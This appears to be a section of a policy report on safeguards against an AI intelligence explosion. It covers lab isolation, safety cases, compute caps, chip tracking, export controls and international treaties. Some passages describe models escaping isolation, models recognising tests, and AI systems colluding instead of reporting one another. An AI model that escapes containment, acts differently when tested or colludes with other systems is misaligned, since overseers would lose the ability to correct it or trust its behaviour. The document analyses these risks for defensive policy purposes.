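A fairly simple program could make the conversion by asking the AI which action would best achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, reporting the result and asking again. The AI would still only be answering questions, but the combined system would act like an agent. The safeguard therefore also depends on who has access to the AI and what they connect it to. A company that kept to non-agentic AI would also have to give up the coding agents that now speed up its research, which could put it at a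 disadvantage unless its rivals did the same. The guardrail is easier to adopt, since a company can add it to the agents it already has.

### Isolated research environments

Isolation is the modern form of Chalmers's external constraint. Chan and colleagues recommend it for automated AI research, and OpenAI now uses it for frontier training. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI restricts what a model can do inside its environment, separates the work from the underlying computer, and disconnects the whole cluster from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to get past these barriers so that staff can fix any weaknesses.

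After the Hugging Face break-in in July and the lapse in September that let a research model reach the internet, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone. It now also monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools. Neither incident involved a superintelligence. The failures show that a well-funded company with strong reasons to contain its models can still fail to do so, though they don't show that isolation is impossible.

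Help Net Security reported in August that monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered, and that the stricter security had significantly delayed frontier research. A company in a close race would be tempted to cut back on these measures to save time and money. The internal tests are also limited, because today's strongest models may miss a weakness that the next one would find.

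A more basic limitation of isolation in a self-improvement loop is that the company wants to use the new model the research produces. However secure the environment is, the company eventually has to release the model, or at least let it begin designing its successor. Isolation gives people time to examine the model first, so its value depends on how well they examine it.

### Safety cases before training continues

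A safety case sets out the reasons for believing such a step is safe. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, which is essential in a self-improvement loop.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies write a safety case before any frontier reinforcement learning run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and each could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Training would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

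OpenAI also wants companies to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output, which would help them deal with flaws that newer models inherit. If staff discovered in March that a model from January was dishonest, they would need to know which training data it had written and which answers it had graded before they could remove its influence from newer models. A later discovery could leave them with more generations of models to repair.

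The proposal covers only reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It admits they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. By November it had introduced safety cases into its own process. Mowshowitz wasn't sure the September plan would be enough, but thought carrying it out in full would be a vast improvement.

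A developer can argue that a model is safe because it is unable to do serious harm, because containment would stop it, or because it wouldn't try. The first argument weakens as models improve, and the failures of 2026 weakened the second. The safety case therefore depends increasingly on evidence about the model's intentions, which comes largely from monitoring its reasoning and behaviour.

That evidence is becoming less reliable, as models get harder to monitor and show more signs of recognising tests. In its guidelines, OpenAI therefore asks developers to measure how often models recognise tests, and to stop if the rate passes a set limit. It also asks them to keep a model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from the automated graders used in training, since rewarding reasoning that looks good could make it less informative. These precautions may keep the evidence reliable for longer. If monitoring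 deteriorates anyway, the safety case should fail if assessed honestly, and the company would have to accept that result despite commercial pressure.

### Whether several superintelligences would check one another

Some people hope that if there were several AIs of similar strength, no single one would have to be trustworthy. Each could inspect the others' work, report dangerous behaviour and resist an attempt to take over. Chalmers thought other advanced systems might block an AI determined to create ever more powerful successors, provided it wasn't the first of its kind. Companies already rely on a modest version of this idea. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI expects AI to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models.

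The hope that AI systems will catch one another's errors depends on the systems being about equally capable, which an accelerating self-improvement loop could prevent. The systems would also need to have different flaws. Companies train their models with similar methods on much of the same data, so an AI that is supposed to catch another's error may make the same one.

Even systems with different flaws might benefit more from cooperating with each other than from reporting each other to people. Developers could try to reward reporting, but they would need a way to tell whether a report was true, and the systems might understand the evidence far better than the developers did.

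A balance of power between AI systems might not protect people. Two great powers can hold each other in check while both ignore a small country, and AI systems that faithfully served rival owners might continue their owners' conflicts. Robin Hanson has argued that whether AI obeys the law matters more than whether it shares human values. Chalmers replied that an AI much more powerful than people, with quite different values, would have little reason to obey human laws. He added that laws made by such systems might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

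## Limiting chips, data centres and automated industry

Alignment and containment act on an AI system itself, but governments could also limit the hardware it runs on. These limits would most directly affect the AI-technology and full-stack explosions.

### Why chips are easier to control than algorithms

Algorithms are easy to copy and hide, whereas advanced chips are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. The physicist Anthony Aguirre compares them to enriched uranium in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures the vast majority of these chips, and a handful of companies design them. A government could therefore regulate most of the supply through a few firms.

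Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide because they use so much power. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, puts the power use of an eight-chip AI server at about 12 kilowatts. At that rate, 100,000 chips draw 150 megawatts continuously, and an inspector could look for the grid connection.

Chip factories take years to build, so a ban on new ones would not affect the supply of chips until those factories would have opened. A government that needed faster results would have to restrict deliveries from existing factories or the use of chips already sold.

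### Caps on training and running AI

Aguirre proposes capping the total computation behind any AI output, including the training of the model that produced it, at 10^27 FLOP, and the speed of any AI system at 10^20 FLOP per second. When he published the proposal in March 2025, no developer had trained a system with 10^27 FLOP. By his rough conversion, the speed cap equals about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and a cluster of that size would reach the total cap in 116 days.

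For the first cap, Aguirre counts the main training run, fine-tuning, data preparation and the training of any larger model that supplied training data, so a developer could not evade the cap by training a small model to imitate an illegal one. The count excludes computation used to produce an input that a person then changed significantly. It also excludes trial models that people examine and discard, so a company could learn a great deal from experiments without using up its allowance.

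Enforcement would begin with the US government asking companies to stop any new training run above the cap. Within about a year, developers would have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. Any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The governor would by default be the company that sold the chips. An international agency would later take over part of this.

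The caps would still allow very capable AI. Binder uses an estimate that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match a human brain, so one system at the speed cap could do the thinking of 100,000 people. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 100 either way, so the true number could be anywhere from a thousand to ten million. Aguirre admits that a compute limit is a blunt tool and, unless it is quite low, unlikely to prevent AI that could seriously disrupt society. He therefore also proposes licensing and strict legal liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous.

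### How a fixed cap erodes

If the efficiency of algorithms multiplies by g each year, then after t years a fixed cap allows g^t times as much effective compute as it did at the start:

| Years since the cap began | g = 2.5 | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 16 | 27 | 216 |
| 5 | 98 | 243 | 7,776 |

Nobody knows which column is right. The lowest rate comes from a study of image recognition that Aguirre cites, and he concedes that if the most capable systems improve at that rate, a cap won't be useful for very long. Davidson and Houlden's figures give a rate of about 3. They imply that effective compute rises tenfold each year, with about half of the rise coming from software. Because these gains multiply, half of a tenfold rise is the square root of 10, or 3.2. Forethought has also said that effective training compute was doubling every three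 months, which is a 16-fold rise each year and by the same method gives a rate of 4.

At a rate of 6, software would improve about 1.6 times as fast as at a rate of 3. METR's central estimate for Anthropic's overall acceleration was higher than 1.6, though it covers one company and measures benchmark scores, not the compute needed to reach them. The right-hand column is a pessimistic case, but planners shouldn't dismiss it.

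To hold capability steady, an agency would have to lower the cap as fast as algorithms improved, a power Aguirre would give his international agency. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a cap of 10^27 would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^25 after three years. If they improved sixfold a year, it would have to fall to 4.6 × 10^24. Under his plan, developers today would not have to register runs below 10^25. The cap would fall past that level after 4.2 years in the first case and 2.6 in the second, and many more organisations would then be able to break the rule. Aguirre also cites a fall of about 30% a year in the cost of the same hardware performance, so a $5 million cluster would cost $1.7 million three years later.

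The agency would also have to guess the rate, using evidence that companies have reasons to keep secret. If it assumed 3 and the true rate was 6, the cap would be eight times too loose after three years. The opposite mistake would make the cap eight times too strict and ban harmless work. A lower training cap would not affect models that developers have already trained. To limit those, the agency would have to lower the speed cap too, and data centres would have to switch off chips they had paid for.

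A moratorium on new data centres would not require these measurements. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have announced a bill to impose one in the United States. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* gives broad bans on new data centres as an example of the poorly reasoned policy that a political backlash could produce. A moratorium would slow the growth of compute, but companies could still use existing chips however they liked.

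### Location checks and controls built into chips

A cap on hardware is only as good as the authorities' knowledge of where the hardware is. Each chip can hold a secret cryptographic key that lets it sign messages. To check its location, a trusted station sends it a message and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ (speed of light × reply time) / 2

If a chip's reply reaches the station 10 milliseconds after the station's request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look nearer without extracting its key and signing replies from somewhere else. If the chip goes offline, the missing reply indicates that something is wrong, but not where the chip is.

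The same key makes stronger controls possible. Manufacturers could restrict which other chips a chip may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster. They could also make a chip stop after a licensed amount of computation. Aguirre argues that current chips have the features needed for a first version, and that phone makers use similar ones to lock stolen phones remotely. More secure versions would need new generations of chips.

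Washington is considering only the mildest of these ideas. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have gone to countries such as China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals as the options. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but not in writing, that they could track the chips.

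Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the company says it will require foreign firms that rent out its chips to install software that can report where the chips are for US government audits.

The bill leaves many decisions to the Commerce Department. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March version would accept "periodic" audits. Nuclear inspectors arrive at random or at short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move material beforehand. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, a fixed compute cap would be only one-sixth as strict by the end of that time.

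### Export controls in late 2026

A chip can pass a location check in Malaysia while a Chinese company rents it over the internet. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November addresses this by requiring suppliers to get a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a company based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By Aguirre's conversion, those chips would need 42 years to reach his training cap, so the rule applies to far smaller clusters than his plan would stop.

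The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. Data centres that serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the supplier must assume that it serves such customers, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The department now also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Qualifying recipients with US headquarters are exempt, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

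Congress may go further with three bills that are not yet law. Eastland reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. One is the Chip Security Act. The second, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the third, the Match Act, would restrict the tools that ASML and others sell to Chinese chipmakers.

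These controls affect who gets chips, but they don't limit how many exist or what American companies do with them. They could delay an explosion in China, especially one that depended on new chip factories. They would not slow one in the United States, and might speed it up slightly if American laboratories got chips that would otherwise have gone to China.

### What hardware limits miss, and the defenders' replies

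A software explosion could proceed on existing chips. Forethought guesses that software alone could raise effective compute about a trillionfold before reaching physical limits. A freeze on chips would weaken the feedback loop, but Davidson and Houlden's best guess for research returns already accounts for this weakening and is still just above the tipping point for accelerating progress.

Aguirre's plan partly addresses this, since a governor could also withhold permission from existing chips. In addition, if an AI designs its successor without significant human input, the computation used counts towards the successor's total, so fully automated research would use up its own allowance. But a significant human contribution resets the count, and people were still heavily involved in the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

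Developers could also spread training over many sites. A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each have as many chips as one 100,000-chip cluster, and each would barely reach the size at which Aguirre's permissions begin. Defenders of the limits reply that training a large model still requires very fast connections between chips. Rules can also count sites together, as the November export rule does for data centres that share resources or balance workloads. Aguirre counts computation by model, wherever it takes place. But if slower connections become good enough for this training, inspectors will have to find many ordinary-looking sites and prove that they worked on the same model.

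A cap on training alone would leave another gap, because a model can often give better answers if it computes for longer. Aguirre therefore also limits speed and counts the computation behind each answer. Under these limits, a model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP could still spend another 10^26 on a single answer, which would take more than 11 days at the maximum speed.

If American prosecutors are right, smuggling is already a large business. In March 2026 they charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That sum would buy about 9,000 eight-chip servers at the hardware price Binder gives, $275,000 each, and their combined speed would be nearly three times Aguirre's cap.

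Licences that expire are the best defence against smuggling, because a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out, even if nobody found it, whereas location checks can only alert someone that a chip may have been moved. Neither measure works on chips that were made without these controls and are kept offline, and the number of such chips will grow until the controls are required.

### When robots build factories and more robots

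A full-stack explosion needs robots that can make chips, and such robots could make most other things too. In 2025 Forethought's researchers called this wider process an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories and the factories build more robots. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones in the same time, so output keeps doubling at a steady rate as long as resources last. If the robots also improve robot technology, each doubling takes less time than the last.

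In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder estimates how fast such an explosion would go, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. There would be no point in building many more factories without workers to staff them, but if factories could also produce the workers, an economy could put nearly all its output into growth.

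With a single industry, the growth rate would be:

g = (1 − a)/k − d

Here a is the share of output that the industry uses up as materials and energy, k is the amount of equipment needed to produce one unit of output a year, and d is the share of equipment that wears out each year. Suppose a is 0.4, k is 0.7 and d is 0.05. Then g is about 0.81, and output doubles in a little over 10 months. If people consume half of what remains after materials and energy, doubling takes 22 months. Binder solves the same problem for all the industries together and gets similar results:

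| Binder's assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Factories run at emergency levels and all output goes into growth | About 11 months |
| Factories run as they do now, and robots and AI cost ten times as much as expected | Just over 2 years |
| Half of output goes into growth | 20 months |
| Solar, batteries and nuclear power replace fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 |

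He regards these figures as cautious because he assumes no new technology apart from AI that can do human work. They apply to an economy that has already reorganised around heavy industry. He expects today's economy to take several years to double its total output. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

The calculation shows how fast such an economy could grow if AI and robots could do all the work, not that they will. Current robot production gives some idea of how realistic that pace is. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* looked at past surges in demand, such as wartime mobilisation, and found that a similar surge might double the output of established types of robot every 10 to 16 months. New factories take 10 to 12 months to build in China, sometimes as little as six, and more than two years in most Western countries.

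The main dispute is over whether chip production would limit growth. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought it very plausible that advanced chip production would become the bottleneck, because it is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the necessary equipment to hold growth back much, though he had not studied the question in detail. If the commenter is right, limits on chipmaking would slow industrial growth as a whole.

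### The missing safeguards for automated industry

If Binder is right, compute rules would not restrict most of an industrial explosion. His central estimate is that replacing one worker takes about 2.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, averaged over the year. A site just below the size at which Aguirre would require permission could therefore supply the computing to replace more than 4,000 workers, and a single system at Aguirre's speed cap could supply enough for more than 400,000. A robot with its own human-level computer would use a hundred-thousandth of that cap. A training cap could delay the AI needed for this, but once that AI exists, companies can run it in many factories without breaking either limit.

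Hardly anyone has proposed safeguards specifically for this process. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) come closest. They suggest building robots for specialised tasks, setting compulsory security standards and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities for civilian use. They worry that an enemy or a rogue AI might hijack millions of robots at once, but they find few if any restrictions that wouldn't harm economic competitiveness.

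Security standards would make a fast-growing robot workforce safer without slowing its growth. Specialisation might not slow it either. A robot that can only weld cannot copy itself, but a factory of specialised machines can build more of each kind. Binder also expects specialised machines to be more efficient than humanoid ones for much of the work. There is little existing law to build on. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, judge current policies on industrial robots and self-driving vehicles insufficient even for the risks of AI-driven robots in general, such as physical harm and mass surveillance.

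Governments could use their ordinary powers over land, mines, factories and grid connections to limit how fast automated industry grows. Electricity is a sensible place to start, because every automated factory needs it and Binder expects its supply to expand relatively slowly. An agency could license new power supply for automated industry in yearly amounts and check meter readings to see whether anyone exceeded them. Nobody has worked this out as a safeguard against an industrial explosion. It would have to distinguish robot factories from hospitals and housing estates that need power just as badly.

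Binder doubts that any country could keep such limits alone. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighbouring one, and if the United States held back while China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. With output doubling every year, a two-year lead would mean four times the production, including four times as many weapons.

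## Making limits hold between rival companies and states

Binder's doubt about robots applies to almost any limit on AI, because a country or company that slows down alone may fall behind. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) call a measure local if it makes one AI safe and global if it covers every AI on Earth. Alignment, containment and company policies are local, so they protect the world only if something extends them to everyone who could build a dangerous system.

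### Why rivals race when both would rather slow down

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers are invented, higher is better, and A's result comes first:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Developers A and B would both rather slow down together than race together. But if B slows down, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both race and end up with 1 each.

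A penalty for racing can change this. If the expected penalty is more than one point, slowing down becomes the better choice whatever the other developer does. A penalty of 5 points is enough if the chance of getting caught is above 20%.

Greater fear of AI also changes the payoffs in the table, though perhaps not enough to stop the race. Suppose both developers decide that winning is worth only 2, because the winner might lose control of its AI. Each would then slow down if it expected the other to do so, but would still race if it expected the other to race. With these numbers, A should slow down only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. If both also came to believe that a race between them was worse than being left behind, each would slow down even if the other raced.

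Cheating is less attractive if the other side can respond. If the points in the original table are monthly results under a one-year agreement, an honest developer gets 36 points over the year. A developer that cheats gets 4 a month until the other developer finds out, and 1 a month after that, when both are racing. Cheating therefore gets more points only if it stays hidden for more than eight months. In an intelligence explosion, inspectors would have to detect cheating much faster, because a lead of a few months could become impossible to close.

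Anthropic faced this problem in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer that is far ahead can pause and still be ahead when it resumes. But if every company followed this rule, those behind would never pause, and the leader would pause only until its lead ran out. Anthropic's six-week delay in November suggests it will still accept some disadvantage alone.

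Countries, like companies, can lose their lead if they pause alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

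### Older ideas for covering every AI

Turchin and colleagues sorted the global proposals by how many AI systems would exist in the end.

Governments could try to prevent advanced AI entirely by banning it or restricting something required to build it, such as chip factories, of which there were about 200 when the paper was written. The paper rejects this as unethical, because people would lose the benefits of AI, and as ineffective, because the pressure to build it is so strong. Enforcement would require something close to a world government.

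If there is to be only one powerful AI, the first would stop anyone from building another. A milder version is the "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people that watches the world but does not improve itself. But if an American AI shut down a Chinese project, that might be an act of war. Even the intention to build such a system could provoke a pre-emptive strike.

A network of many AIs could instead police its members, much as an immune system stops a single cell from growing out of control. However, the network might collapse into war or rule by one AI, and a rogue member might release a deadly virus before the others could react.

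People could also become part of the AI, through brain implants or by copying human minds into computers. Copying minds is far off, if it is possible at all, and a more powerful AI that no longer needed its human parts might still emerge.

The paper prefers more modest measures, such as selling alignment tools as a service, like antivirus software. Developers would have a selfish reason to buy them, so the tools could spread without a treaty. But a buyer could still align an AI with a dangerous goal, and the tools wouldn't stop anyone from racing.

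### Voluntary coordination and the White House accord

Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic could take the first step alone, and committed to it. The second is hard because of the incentives shown in the payoff table, and perhaps because of antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit production. Altman and Musk endorsed the call for a slowdown, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), but their endorsements did not commit either of them to a particular pace.

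Later that month Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

On 3 December, US officials and the companies that signed the AI accord agreed on dates for carrying it out. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI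 accord on Thursday*.

The accord could make dangerous behaviour easier to notice, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone improves AI. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment but not its permission to train models, which is a small penalty in the payoff table. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

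### National law

A national law can impose the same limit on every domestic company, so that none has to fear losing to a less honest domestic rival. But the penalty must be large enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law. If a lead is worth $5 billion and the chance of getting caught is 50%, a fine deters only if it exceeds $10 billion. The power to stop a company's training runs may therefore deter better than any fine a legislature is likely to pass.

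Even short delays are contentious. A US executive order of June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before developers release them to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The period is tied to release, so a company can use the model for its own research in the meantime. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to that research, but American law cannot impose it on a laboratory in China.

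### MIRI's draft treaty

A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's proposed cap. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and developers could give existing models at most 10^23 FLOP of further training. Some models had already passed the main limit in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system.

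The United States and China would form the first Executive Council, and either could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. Before a run that needed approval, the developer would provide all its code and training data and an estimate of the computation. On-site inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing, and they would check that it used only methods from an approved list. The technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities, and could exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

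Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. In 2025 those chips cost about $500,000. At full theoretical speed they would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a banned run hidden on one such cluster would be slow. But they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so a small group could still carry out a reportable run without reporting it.

Compute limits become less effective as algorithms improve, so the draft would also ban research that advances general AI. Its authors consider this regrettable but necessary. Slow progress would at least give warning that the limits were failing, whereas a breakthrough might not. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 in one step.

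The paper concedes that the treaty would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create monitoring powers that a government could abuse. It argues that the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. It admits that the political will for a treaty doesn't exist, and suggests starting with transparency measures and building up in stages.

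The draft's focus on training may already be out of date. It warns that once AI can automate much of AI research, governments will also have to control how people run existing models, which would take more intrusive inspections. METR's finding that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that negotiators would have to include such controls from the start.

### What an inspector could see

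An inspector would have to establish what known data centres are doing and whether hidden ones exist, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

Checking that rivals are keeping to a limit starts with finding their AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because a secret data centre is hard to detect. Inspectors could compare manufacturers' sales records with the chips they find at each site. Voluntary declarations would not be enough, since each government would suspect the other of leaving some chips out.

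Next, the inspector compares each site's electricity use with the work its owner has declared. If the declared jobs need 80,000 chips and the meter shows 100,000 running, the owner has to explain the other 20,000. But a site with 100,000 chips could hide 1,000 within a 1% measurement error, and at full speed those 1,000 could reach MIRI's limit in 12 days. Devices that record traffic between chips would help, because training a large model usually needs far more communication between chips than answering users does.

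The inspector then checks the declared training runs. A developer could save regular snapshots of a model, and the inspector could repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training on secure chips to see whether the results match. If the developer has lied about 5% of the stretches, checking 50 would expose the lie 92% of the time. If it has lied about only 1%, the chance falls to about 40%.

Algorithmic research is the hardest to detect because it needs no visible facility. MIRI's draft relies on intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers, an approach that is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Automation weakens this approach. If each member of a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 200 staff has an 87% chance of being exposed that year. If AI agents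 replace all but 20 of them, the chance falls to 18%.

The readiness column below is a rough judgement for December 2026:

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and intelligence | Where most chips went | Smuggled chips, small sites | Usable now |
| Inspectors on site | Number of chips, code and data for declared runs | Undeclared sites | Usable once states admit them |
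| Power meters and network taps | Whether activity matches the declared work | Small discrepancies | Parts exist, but the full method needs testing |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the records of the run are true | Runs that nobody declared | Needs development at full scale |
| Logs and controls built into chips | What each chip computed | Older or insecure chips | Early stage |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects, banned research | Small or heavily automated teams | Usable now, but weak where staff can't speak freely |

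Countries can cheat on a treaty even when nearly all of them have signed it. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Inspections would make cheating harder, though Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be very difficult to build inspection methods that withstand a highly capable AI working for the cheater.

A state that already has a secret lead is a harder case, because it could sign a treaty and continue its work in private. Other states could protect themselves by keeping their chips, ready to resume work if they found a violation. But if every state kept its chips, a violator could also move quickly. Scher and colleagues note that if everyone dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They instead propose keeping the chips and relying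 on monitoring, partly so that people can keep using today's AI.

More information can also make a race worse. Turchin and colleagues cite work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others in which competing teams are safer if they don't know their own or each other's capabilities. Inspectors could therefore report whether a project complied without revealing how good its models were.

### Deterrence by sabotage

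*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a way to make limits hold without a treaty, called mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that saw a rival close to dominating the world through AI would sabotage the project, with covert cyberattacks on its training runs or, if those failed, physical attacks on its data centres. If every state expected this response, none would gain by trying to get ahead alone, so the payoff of 4 for racing against a slower rival would disappear from the table.

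A state's threat to attack a rival's dangerous AI project works only if the state can see the project in time and damage it badly enough. A software explosion might leave only weeks to do both, and copies of the model could survive an attack on one data centre.

Mistakes are likely too. Suppose that 2 of 100 large AI projects are dangerous bids for dominance, and that an intelligence agency correctly identifies such bids 90% of the time and raises false alarms about 5% of the harmless projects. On average, it would raise 1.8 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be wrong. The target could also mistake an accident for sabotage. Training runs often fail because of bugs, and a government that blamed a rival might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

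Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities. GovAI likewise recommends clarifying how deterrence would apply, to avoid unexpected escalation. These measures would reduce the danger, but states would still have to agree on what counts as going too far, which is much of what they would have to settle in a treaty.

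The comparison with nuclear deterrence also has an important weakness. Nuclear powers deter one another from using weapons that already exist, and enough of those weapons would survive a first strike to punish the attacker. Sabotage has to stop a weapon from being built, and once the weapon exists, it may be too late to punish anyone. AI progress is also gradual, with no equivalent of a test explosion that distant instruments can detect.

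Arms control is a more useful comparison. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and they later let each other verify cuts in their arsenals. Scher and colleagues say such precedents show that rivals can accept limits, but not that the limits will work for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably reduced the number of states with nuclear weapons, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired them. An AI treaty with the same record would be a failure if one misaligned superintelligence could end human control.

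### US–China talks and the opposition to slowing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. In September, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, they added a channel for warnings about AI incidents and planned the next round of talks for November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a November speech that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

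The White House announced the US-China AI incident channel without specifying which incidents would justify a warning or what each side would have to disclose. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. An AI agent that broke into websites in the other country would be a likely case. The channel could help prevent a war over an accident, but it would not require either side to slow down.

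Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). They also promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported. Days earlier, Washington had stepped up efforts to restrict China's access to AI technology, and China had threatened countermeasures. At the start of December, the two countries have a dialogue and a planned warning channel, but no agreed limit on training or research. The two leaders are due to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami.

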